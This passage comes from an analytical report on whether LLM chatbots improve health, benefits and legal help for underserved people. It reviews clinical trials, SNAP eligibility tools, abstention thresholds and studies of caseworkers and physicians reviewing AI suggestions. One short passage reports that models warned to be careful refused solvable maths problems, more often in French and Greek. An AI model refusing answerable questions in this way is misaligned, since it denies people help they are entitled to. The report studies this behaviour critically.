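| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in failures, although the table shows slightly more failures with the tool. The 23% comes from adjusting statistically for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjustment is reasonable, since one large clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the other. But the odds ratio of 0.77 has a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool could have prevented many of the failures or caused a few. In absolute terms, the plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

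The officers' notes did improve again. Independent reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. The tool cost four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, told the reporters that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in outcomes, because most people who visit a clinic get better anyway.

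The two studies make it likely that AI Consult improved clinical decisions, but they don't establish whether it improved patients' health. Penda already had regular audits and unusually good records, so the tool might help more in a weaker clinic, if that clinic could get its staff to use it. Neither study tested whether the tool improves access to care, because every patient saw a clinician.

### Villages, benefits offices and legal aid

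A proper comparison is hard to run where help is scarcest. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a health chatbot with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of whom lived in rural areas. They had to abandon a control group that would have received ordinary care, partly because there were too few primary care doctors to provide it. Instead, everyone used the chatbot, and half first watched short videos on how to talk to it.

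The videos helped people understand their own health needs. On a five-point scale of this understanding, judged from their conversations, those who had watched the videos averaged 2.95, compared with 2.34 for the others. The gain was smaller in rural areas (0.53) than in cities (0.73). In an earlier pilot, only four of ten people in mountainous areas managed to finish a consultation, until the developers adapted the chatbot to poor connections. People with the fewest doctors may also have the worst internet, which can keep them from using a chatbot at all.

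Two other studies are relevant to this question but don't answer it. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, included patients who had no chatbot, but all the patients were already on their way to a specialist. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. These questions are more realistic than exam questions, but the study used them to test models and did not follow patients.

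No published trial appears to have tested whether using a chatbot helps tenants keep their homes or litigants win their cases. The closest evidence comes from unemployment benefits. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department on a system that suggests questions for officials to ask when a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended. The officials liked the system, and their questions were much better than those in the state's past records. But officials who worked on the same cases without AI did just as well.

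If the researchers had compared the new system only with past records, as an agency with a small budget might, they would have credited the AI with an improvement that happened without it. People may work more carefully when they know that someone is studying them.

In the same paper, from March 2026, Magesh and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect and that the error rate in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system is between 20% and 40%. These estimates show that a chatbot doesn't have to be nearly perfect to compete with the office that people now deal with. The 44% isn't directly comparable to the result from the Public Benefits Bench, where models missed about 42% of the points even with web search and conversation, because a wrong decision on a file is different from a missing point in an answer. Some incorrect denials may also involve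 a faulty procedure rather than a family who qualified.

### People who have nobody else to ask

The access argument assumes that many people use chatbots because they can't get other help. Surveys cited by Bean and colleagues found that one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month. Neither that figure nor OpenAI's figure of 40 million people a day separates users who had a doctor to ask from those who didn't.

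A small set of interviews gives a better idea of why people would want a chatbot. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people who had applied for SNAP and been refused at least once. They described hours on hold, emails that went unanswered for days or weeks, and refusal letters so vague that they reapplied without knowing what had been wrong. Some had given up on an application.

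The participants then tried a chatbot based on GPT-4o and Indiana's policy manual. One liked not having to wait on the phone for an hour. Others thought they would speak more freely to a machine, because they felt ashamed asking an official for help.

Five of the ten accepted the chatbot's answers without checking them, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Others said they would check an official website or call the SNAP office. That is sensible, but it takes time that the chatbot was supposed to save them. The people who save the most time are those who trust the chatbot completely, and they are also the most exposed to its mistakes.

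Their experience of human caseworkers varied just as much. One man had no lease to prove his housing costs, and his caseworker suggested another document he could use. Another participant said a caseworker had falsely recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars. Whether a chatbot would be an improvement depends on the kind of caseworker someone would otherwise get.

Nine of the ten people interviewed had a university or professional degree, and they rated their own digital skills highly. The researchers found them on a Reddit forum about food assistance. Half of the group didn't check the answers, and people with less schooling may well be less likely to check, but ten interviews are too few to establish that. The researchers also didn't measure whether the answers were right or whether anyone received benefits as a result.

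### Adding a chatbot or replacing a person

How much a chatbot helps depends on what people would use without it. In the invented example from the earlier discussion of access, a tenant facing eviction makes a serious legal mistake 60% of the time alone, 25% with a chatbot and 5% with a lawyer. Suppose that 40 of 100 tenants have a legal aid lawyer and 60 don't. In the first column of figures, those 60 have no help. In the second, they search the web and do as well as they would with a chatbot, which is roughly what Bean and colleagues found for medical decisions.

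| Serious mistakes per 100 tenants | The 60 have no help | The 60 search the web |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 38 | 17 |
| Chatbot for the 60 without a lawyer | 17 | 17 |
| Chatbot for everyone, and no lawyers | 25 | 25 |

Giving a chatbot to the 60 tenants without lawyers prevents more than half of all mistakes if they have no other help, but none if they already search the web. If the chatbot also replaces the lawyers, total mistakes fall in the first case and rise in the second. Even where the total falls, from 38 to 25, the 40 tenants who used to have a lawyer now make ten mistakes instead of two. An agency could truthfully report that its chatbot cut mistakes by a third without mentioning that it made these tenants worse off.

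The case for imperfect help is strongest when the chatbot is added to existing services, people would otherwise have no help, and they can act on what it tells them. A claimant who would otherwise give up on an application after an hour on hold may be in this position. The case is weak for someone with a good internet connection and a common illness, at least with the models of 2024, and it fails when an agency closes its phone line to pay for the chatbot.

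A chatbot can also be worse than no help. A frightened person with the worst headache of their life may be about to call an ambulance when a chatbot tells them to lie down in a dark room.

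## What can engineering do for the people served worst?

An organisation that offers a chatbot can make the chatbot's errors rarer and easier to catch. Most methods improve the average result, but the improvement may not reach the people who get the worst service. Researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on benchmarks, with invented users or exam questions. PeerCoPilot, an assistant for a mental health organisation, is the only system below whose developers tested it with people who depend on the service, and that test had six participants.

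### Testing each group separately

Builders first decide what to aim for. A target for the worst-served group might be that the model gets no more than 10% of answers wrong in any language, whatever its average across languages.

Such a target can change which model a company buys. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared 11 models that choose from a fixed list of answers, as software does when it routes a message or flags abuse, on tests covering 122 languages. In 56 of 232 combinations of test and language, the model that was best in English did significantly worse than another model. Microsoft's Decision-1 came first on an English reading test, but on the same questions in Burmese it scored 0.336 while a model called Jev scored 0.814, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A company that looked only at the English scores would have chosen Decision-1 and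 given Burmese speakers a much worse service than Jev could have provided.

Small groups need as many test questions as large ones, because the precision of a measured error rate depends on the number of questions and hardly at all on the size of the group. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users speak Somali, and a team divides 1,000 test questions among languages in proportion to their users. If the chatbot gets ten of the 50 Somali questions wrong, its true error rate in Somali could be anywhere from 10% to 34%. To measure a rate near 20% to within three percentage points, the team would need about 680 Somali questions.

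Testing many groups with small samples also causes false alarms. If 20 groups each have a true error rate of 10% and the team asks 50 questions per group, there is about a 70% chance that at least one group will have a measured error rate of 18% or more. The team should test the group that appears worst again before drawing conclusions.

Translating an English test and its answer key isn't enough either. For one part of XDecideBench, three people from each of 38 places rated the same messages. Their typical toxicity rating differed from the English one in 54% of cases, although the figure was only 22% across all eight scales. Benefit rules also vary by place, so someone who knows the local rules and the people who ask about them should write both the questions and the answers.

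Some evaluators look at the worst replies instead of the worst-served group. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts, had three models (two of them among the 11) score the replies for harm, and averaged the worst 5% of each model's scores. They argue that ordinary averages hide these failures, but in their results the two measures ranked the models in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. The worst 5% of replies may also be spread evenly across users, so this measure can't replace a breakdown by group.

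### Follow-up questions and retrieval

People often leave out a fact that determines the answer. On the SNAP benchmark, asking follow-up questions improved the answers much more than web search did. A builder can combine such questions with retrieval, in which software looks up documents for the model to answer from.

*TRACE* (Hasan, Cure and Sarkar, 2026) does this for food pantries in Kansas. Suppose someone asks for a pantry that is open on Saturday. TRACE first looks for a place in the request, and if it finds none, it asks for a nearby ZIP code, city or county. It then searches a directory of about 800 pantries for a few that match. Next it checks their written descriptions for looser requirements, such as whether a pantry asks for ID, and fetches more candidates if none fits. A language model writes the reply only after these steps.

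The researchers tested 16 models on 1,000 invented requests. With a plain text search of the directory, an average of 64% of replies met everything the user had asked for. This rose to 88% when the directory also recorded the links between pantries, places and opening hours. The share of replies that named a pantry outside the directory fell from 10.5% to 2.1%. Such a reply could lead a family to spend its petrol money driving to the wrong address.

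Hasan and colleagues conclude that good retrieval makes the choice of model less important. Their results support this for pantries outside the directory, where the gap between the best and worst models fell from 12.7 points to 4.8, but hardly for meeting the request, where it fell only from about 21 points to 20. The smallest model still failed on more than one request in five, so a charity that can afford only a tiny model would not get the full benefit.

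The test also involved no one who needed food, and it scores answers against the directory even when the directory is out of date. Recommending a pantry that closed last month counts as correct if the directory still lists it, and recommending one that opened last week counts as an invention if the directory hasn't added it yet.

Even with the right document, a model can leave out most of what matters. In experiments reported in Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, Georgetown University researchers gave GPT-4o the policy documents of several states and asked it about SNAP and Medicaid. For SNAP, its answers averaged 83% to 97% for accuracy, depending on the state, but only 35% to 63% for completeness. Asked for Georgia's eligibility criteria, the model listed an age range of 53 to 59, along with conditions that seem to belong to a work programme. A 30-year-old mother might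 conclude that she was too young for food assistance. The two people who scored the replies were not experts in the states' policies, and the model dates from 2024. Still, the result suggests that giving a model the right documents does more to stop it from making things up than from leaving things out.

Retrieval also depends on someone having collected good sources. Mo, Raman and colleagues (2025) built *PeerCoPilot* with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, whose "peer providers" draw on their own experience of mental illness or addiction to help others with housing, money and work. The assistant searches more than 1,300 services that the staff have vetted. In one comparison, every service it suggested came with contact details, and none of its links were bad. An ordinary model gave contact details for 56% of the services it suggested, and 11% of its links were bad.

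PeerCoPilot did better on health than on housing. Two experts rated how useful the suggestions were in one health case and one housing case. On the health case, PeerCoPilot scored 4.5 out of 5 and the ordinary model scored 4.1, but on the housing case PeerCoPilot scored 3.7 and the ordinary model scored 4.4. The researchers attribute this to the database, which has fewer entries on housing. Restricting a model to vetted sources makes it safer, but less useful on subjects where few sources have been vetted.

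Nine peer providers and six service users tried PeerCoPilot in person, and all nine providers said they were willing to use it. A small group of staff now uses it. The researchers did not measure whether anyone found a home or received a benefit as a result.

### Leaving eligibility to fixed rules

A language model can understand "I clean offices three nights a week", but ordinary software applies an income limit more consistently. PeerCoPilot therefore uses the model to pick out facts such as age, monthly income and savings from the conversation, then uses formulas that people wrote from government websites to determine whether the person is likely to qualify. Two people with the same recorded facts get the same result, and staff can update a formula when the law changes. The main comparisons didn't test whether the formulas were right.

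Writing formulas by hand takes a long time when a city has dozens of programmes. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) had a model write them. Their system, ProADA, turns the published requirements of each programme into a short computer program before the conversation begins. It then runs the program with no information about the user. When the program stops because it lacks a fact, such as a child's age, the language model asks the user for it, stores the answer and runs the program again. This repeats until the program reaches a decision.

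They tested it on BeNYfits, a benchmark of 82 benefits available in New York City, with another language model playing the applicant. The table compares ProADA with GPT-4o reasoning step by step without such programs. ProADA used GPT-4o too. Recall is the share of benefits a household qualified for that the system found, and precision is the share of its "eligible" verdicts that were right. The F1 score combines them:

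F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic households, GPT-4o alone | 25.0% | 18.0% | 20.9 |
| Realistic households, ProADA | 66.7% | 55.8% | 60.8 |
| Varied households, GPT-4o alone | 45.9% | 55.8% | 50.4 |
| Varied households, ProADA | 39.0% | 71.3% | 50.4 |

Averaged across the two sets of households, ProADA scored 55.6 and the best system without generated programs scored 42.2, Toles and colleagues report. ProADA did far better on the 25 realistic households, which the researchers drew from population statistics. It did no better overall on the 56 varied households, and it missed more of the benefits that people in them were entitled to. The researchers chose this second set to cover as many different reasons for qualifying or being refused as possible, so it contains many unusual cases. Both sets are small and the differences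 are uncertain, but they suggest that the method may help least when a family's circumstances are unusual.

Accuracy would have made ProADA look better than it is, because most households don't qualify for most programmes. ProADA made the right decision in 86.8% of the realistic cases, but a program that always answered "not eligible" would have been right in about 84.5%. On the varied set, ProADA was right 63.3% of the time. One of the researchers made 39 of those decisions by hand and got 89.7% right.

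ProADA can't handle the answer "I don't know", and it loses track of which family member it is asking about. Someone who has fled a violent partner without papers may not know the household's exact income, and a caseworker could suggest another way to establish it. The generated program also repeats any error for everyone the error applies to, as happened with the incorrect rules in Colorado's benefits system. But staff can read the program and correct it before launch, which they can't do with a language model's internal calculations.

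The Georgetown researchers also had models write eligibility code. The models did better with detailed instructions and simple rules, but complex rules still needed outside knowledge and human checking. The researchers would like governments to publish official rules in a form that computers can use, an approach called "rules as code". No US agency publishes its eligibility code as open source, so each charity has to translate the rules itself. Official code would help most where rules are clear. A person would still have to judge whether someone had "good cause" to leave a job.

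Fixed rules can also check a decision after an agency has made it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a checker for notices from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. A language model translates the regulations and the agency's stated reason into logical statements. A solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, then compares them with the facts of the case. In one case, a county ended a single person's benefits because the person's income was too high. The income was $2,678.41 and the limit was $2,082, so the reason was consistent with the law.

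The researchers took 50 cases and made a second version of each, with the decision reversed and the reason unchanged. The solver classified about 98% of these correctly. It did less well at identifying the rule that a faulty notice had broken, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

It is easy to catch a notice that approves benefits because the income is too high, but real mistakes are more often about facts. If a county wrongly counts a roommate's wages and the checker receives that total, the notice will pass. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say that the checker evaluates the explanation, not whether the person is eligible. It could still help a legal aid office find notices worth appealing, though all 50 test cases came from people who had already managed to appeal.

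### The same content for every user

Fixed rules help with questions that have formal criteria. For open questions, a builder can try to stop the model from changing its answer according to who is asking. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether a model's knowledge changes with the user. The team trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifier's accuracy stayed between 86% and 87% whoever the user claimed to be, while the accuracy of the model's own answers varied by up to 3.8%. So the model seems to have the same information for everybody but to use it less well for some.

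The method edits the question before the model answers it. Software finds statements about identity, such as "I am a high school student", and a language model judges whether each one affects the correct answer. The software removes those that don't, and the model answers the shortened question. An optional last step adjusts the style for the user, for example by using simpler words, and checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

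The team tested three open-weight models with 18 identities, covering schooling, religion, race, work, age and gender. They measured how far each identity's score was from the average of all 18. Their method reduced this variation by 77% on average, and Llama's scores were about the same as when no identity was given. Telling the models to ignore identity was unreliable and increased the variation by 32% on a test of refusing harmful requests.

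The variation was small to begin with. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the average distance was less than one percentage point. The method also handles only identities that users state outright. It would not remove the dialect, spelling mistakes or earlier conversation that changed models' answers in other experiments.

Removing the wrong words can do harm too. The software once deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. People agreed with 98.8% of the rewrites in a sample of 500, but these were general knowledge questions, in which identity seldom matters. Identity often matters in questions about benefits. If the software removed "I am a refugee" from a question about food assistance, the answer could be wrong because it wouldn't take the person's refugee status into account.

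### Declining to answer

A system can also pass a question to a person when its confidence in an answer is low. This requires a confidence score for each answer, ideally the probability p that the answer is right, and a threshold t. The system answers the question if p is at least t and otherwise passes it to a person.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory to work by Chow in 1970, which balanced the cost of a mistake against the cost of declining. If a wrong answer costs the user L and a handover costs c, answering is the cheaper option when

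(1 − p) × L < c, which means p > 1 − c/L

If a wrong answer about an appeal costs someone $600 and waiting for an adviser costs $60, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If seeing the adviser instead costs $120 in lost pay, the threshold falls to 80%. A single threshold therefore can't suit everyone. People who have trouble reaching an adviser have reason to accept less certain answers, although a mistake may also cost them more.

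The rule also relies on the confidence scores, and these may be less informative for some groups than for others. In this invented example, each of two groups asks 1,000 questions and the system uses the same threshold for both:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without a threshold | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |
| Questions answered with the threshold | 820 | 600 | 1,420 |
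| Wrong answers among those | 20 (2.4%) | 200 (33.3%) | 220 (15.5%) |
| Correct answers withheld | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The overall error rate falls from 20% to 15.5%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would call the threshold a success. But the answers that group B receives are now wrong more often than before. The reason is that most of the system's mistakes about group B are confident ones. If e is a group's original error rate, w is the share of its wrong answers that pass the threshold and r is the share of its right answers that pass, then

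error rate among answered questions = e × w ÷ (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

This is lower than e only if w is smaller than r. For group A, 20% of wrong answers and 89% of right ones pass. For group B, 67% of wrong answers pass but only 57% of right ones. Choosing group B's 400 handovers at random would have worked better, because its error rate would have stayed at about 30%.

Group B receives 100 fewer wrong answers in total, so it could still benefit if a competent person handled all 400 questions. If nobody does, Group B loses 300 right answers to avoid 100 wrong ones.

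Jones and colleagues showed in 2021, using real classifiers, that declining to answer can widen the accuracy gap between groups and even lower accuracy for the groups that already had the worst results (summarised in *Unequal Uncertainty*, 2025).

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found their confidence scores much less useful than in English. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English but only 60% of the time in the African languages; chance would give 50%. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Perfect confidence scores would have raised that to about 51%, and the models' low accuracy accounts for the rest of the shortfall.

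Some of the difference arises because the questions are harder for the models in those languages. On the hardest English questions, the English scores were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. This explanation matters for choosing a fix, but it does not reduce the harm to a person who gets a confident wrong answer in Wolof.

A common repair is to recalibrate the confidence scores, so that answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Grimbly did this separately for each language and reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 43 percentage points to about five. The share of questions the models could safely answer stayed the same. Recalibration changes the scores but keeps their order, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated,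 yet no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A vendor's claim that its model is well calibrated therefore doesn't show that the model will decline questions it would otherwise get wrong.

In other systems, the threshold keeps errors low but makes some groups wait more. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial services on short requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages. Each service sorted requests into 59 categories, and the system handled a request itself only if the service's confidence was at least 0.9. Otherwise, it passed the request on. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the system handled 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Across all three services, the error rate among handled requests was at most 8.2% in any language. Many of the requests passed on had also been sorted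 correctly. For example, when someone asked for the time, the model chose the correct category in both English and Swahili, but its confidence was 0.98 in English and 0.52 in Swahili, so the system passed on the Swahili request.

Clumsy translation from English doesn't explain the whole gap. Yao and colleagues also used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. Among requests that a service got right in both versions, it handled the English translation 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the original.

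Translating requests into English before applying the threshold cut the gap in the 51-language test from between 8.6 and 11.7 points to about one point. Translation is a cheap remedy for simple requests, but it is riskier for an account of an eviction or an illness, where a mistranslated word can change the answer. Grimbly found that machine translation closed only about a quarter of the gap on exam questions of equal difficulty.

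Setting the threshold on English data is risky even for well-served languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Šuppa and Kopčan chose thresholds that allowed an error rate of 5% in English. The same thresholds allowed error rates of 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French.

Telling a model to be careful can also make it reject questions that have answers. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on maths problems, some of which had no solution. Models that were warned about this in their instructions caught more of the impossible problems but also rejected more of the solvable ones. Among models trained on many languages, these needless refusals were more common in French than in English, and most common in Greek. If the same is true of benefits questions, Greek speakers would lose more good answers than English speakers under a general instruction to decline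 when unsure.

### What a statistical guarantee costs

Conformal methods set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. A developer collects a calibration set of questions with known answers, then finds the loosest threshold that is very likely to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. A typical guarantee is that, with 95% certainty, no more than 10% of the answers given will be wrong. This guarantee holds on average over all users, and only if future questions resemble the calibration set. In the example of groups A and B, the overall error rate of 15.5% would satisfy a limit of 16%, even though a third of group B's answers were wrong.

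Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, compared a single threshold with a method that sets one for each group. They repeated the test 500 times with different random splits of a science exam. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, with a limit of 10% wrong:

| | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Trials over the limit |
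|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 12.6% | 98% |
| One threshold for everyone | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| A threshold for each group | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |

The stricter method kept every group within the limit, but the model answered barely half the questions. When the test contained more hard questions than the calibration set, the single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials. A public service could face the same problem if, for example, a change in the law brought in many immigrants with complicated cases. However, the groups in this experiment were easy, medium and hard questions, not groups of people.

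A guarantee for each group also needs data from each group. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% certain that a chatbot gets no more than 10% of a group's questions wrong. Even if the chatbot makes no mistakes in the sample, the developer needs 29 answers, because a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would get 28 in a row right slightly more than 5% of the time. If the developer wants to be 95% certain about several groups at once, the usual correction raises the minimum to 44 answers per group for five groups and to 66 for 50 groups. If the sample contains five mistakes, a single group needs about 100 answers.

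Real requirements can be higher. With a limit of 5%, Yao and colleagues needed at least 300 labelled requests per language to certify a threshold more than half the time, and they managed this on only two of the three services. At 300 each, 51 languages would require collecting and labelling 15,300 requests. The languages with the least text available are likely to have the fewest people who can do this work.

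Even a guarantee for every group covers only the questions the system answers. A chatbot that declined every question in Wolof would satisfy any limit on errors. So a target for the worst-served group needs both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered.

### Monitoring after release

Guarantees and test results go out of date when the law, the users or the model changes. On the SNAP benchmark, some newer models scored lower than the ones they replaced, so an organisation should repeat its group tests before every upgrade. Yao and colleagues recommend reporting how many requests the system handles in each language at the threshold in use. That figure is easy to collect because nobody has to check whether the answers were right.

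Checking the answers takes more work. An organisation could give each group an error budget, for example 5% of answers, and have someone who knows the rules and the language check 100 answers per group each week. It also needs to agree on a stopping rule before release, when nobody is yet under pressure to explain away bad results. Suppose it stops automatic answers for a group if at least ten of the week's 100 are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 3% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 15%, the next weekly check will trigger it about 94% of the time.

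With ten groups, at least one false alarm would occur in about a quarter of all weeks, so staff need a quick way to recheck before they shut anything down. In a small group, a fault could go unnoticed for a month, because a language with 25 questions a week takes four weeks to reach 100 answers. The organisation can check every answer in that language, or set a higher confidence threshold for it at first.

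Evaluators also have to decide in advance what counts as an error. New York's technology office left some questions out when it calculated the MyCity chatbot's accuracy. Unanswered questions and answers that omit a deadline should count as errors, because otherwise a chatbot can score better by saying less.

Incident reports can reveal faults that a weekly sample misses, such as a wrong phone number for one county. People should be able to report a problem by phone and in their own language, without knowing that a language model caused it. But people will seldom report omissions, so a fall in reports is weak evidence that a service has improved. No published trial seems to have tested a scheme like this on a benefits or legal chatbot.

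A threshold and a stopping rule both work only if somebody is available to take over. In the example of groups A and B, the system hands over 580 of the 2,000 questions, and 400 of them come from group B. If group B speaks Somali and the advisers speak only English, most of the people waiting for help won't be able to talk to the person who answers. An organisation should check whether it can staff those handovers before it chooses a threshold, because every question beyond its advisers' capacity becomes a refusal.

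## Does human review catch the errors?

Organisations worried about a model's mistakes often have a person check its answers. The reviewer can correct wrong answers but can also reject right ones, so review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the mistaken rejections.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones, which leaves 60, and spoils 5% of the 900 right ones, which adds 45. The organisation now has 105 errors instead of 100, and it has paid for the reviewer. If e is the model's error rate, c the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects and s the share of right answers the reviewer spoils, review helps only when

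e × c > (1 − e) × s

If a model's error rate is 10%, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely. The same reviewer would cut a poor model's errors from 300 to 215 but raise a very good model's from 20 to 61. An organisation that upgrades its model and keeps its old review process could therefore be paying for review that adds errors. But the formula counts every error equally, and correcting one eviction deadline may matter more than spoiling several trivial answers.

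### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, without manuals or web searches. The questions came from a set of 770 based on common mistakes in SNAP cases, and two experts had confirmed the correct answer to each.

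A control group saw only the questions, while the other participants also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers fixed the share of correct suggestions in advance, at ten levels from 53% to 100%, so that the results would still be useful as chatbots improved.

| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% right | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% right | 17 | 73.2% |
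| 96–100% right | 51 | 76.3% |

The best chatbots raised scores by 27 percentage points and the worst by eight. So the chatbot helped the caseworkers, but that is a different matter from whether the caseworkers corrected the chatbot. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a right and a wrong suggestion, and compared how people did with each:

| Caseworkers' accuracy | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
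|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy questions | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| 11 medium questions | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| 20 hard questions | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% |

Gosciak and colleagues report that the chatbot's wrong suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, by roughly two-thirds (60% according to the figures in the table). Most caseworkers would have answered these questions correctly without the chatbot's suggestions.

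If we treat the caseworkers as reviewers, they corrected 18.5% of the chatbot's wrong suggestions and replaced 27.1% of its right ones with wrong answers. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the chatbot is wrong more than 59% of the time. If a chatbot got 150 of 1,000 such questions wrong, about 350 answers would be wrong after review. These questions were harder than the rest of the test, and at work the caseworkers could have looked up the rules. Still, the caseworkers seldom corrected wrong suggestions in this test, although Gosciak and colleagues chose to study them partly because trained professionals can stop wrong answers from reaching clients.

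Caseworkers' scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy until that accuracy reached about 80%, then began to lag behind it. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers scored 22% alone and 65% when every suggestion they saw was right, though they could have scored 100% by accepting every suggestion.

The plateau seems to arise because caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions on average, and their agreement didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Someone who accepted 70% of a perfect chatbot's suggestions and answered 49% of the rest correctly on their own would score about 85%. The caseworkers' real scores were lower, perhaps because they rejected advice on questions where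 they were confident but wrong.

Gosciak and colleagues think that people not using good advice will be the larger problem as chatbots improve. That may be true eventually, but the real chatbot that inspired the study still makes many mistakes. It answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers also asked it 89 of the questions in open-ended form, which is closer to how clients ask, and it answered 76% of those correctly.

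### Nava's pilot

That chatbot belongs to Nava, a company that builds technology for government services. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot drew on approved sources and linked to them, so caseworkers could check its answers.

About 65% of the caseworkers used the tool, and they sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use fell over time, but it was higher at sites that took part in training and where colleagues encouraged one another. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* also stresses the need for continuing support. The tool's answers were at the reading level of a 16- to 18-year-old, well above the recommended level.

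Nava reports that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This figure comes from the experiment, not the pilot, and is roughly the average gain of 21 percentage points divided by the unaided score of 49%. More than half of the caseworkers who saw suggestions in the experiment got them from a simulated chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, and Nava's own chatbot was less accurate than that. The pilot's published results cover use, satisfaction and workload, but not whether clients received better advice.

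### Doctors who leave out good advice

Doctors also leave good advice unused, though they know more about their subject than these caseworkers knew about SNAP. Wu and colleagues, who built the NOHARM benchmark, ran a randomised trial with 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, consult GPT-5.4 for two, and use anything they liked for the other two.

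The physicians wrote modestly better plans when they had access to AI. Only 72 of them sent the GPT-5.4 assistant any messages, and those who did averaged 1.8 per case. They often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans, and they scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

But the physicians also thought of things the model missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's advice alone. No physician actually did this. The scoring also rewards complete plans, and a busy doctor may leave out routine counselling because it seems too obvious to write down.

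Other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials published between 2024 and 2026. AI improved doctors' performance in two of them, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than AI alone in any of the three.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to apply the test for useful review. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then could revise each answer after seeing one from CORA, a tool that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

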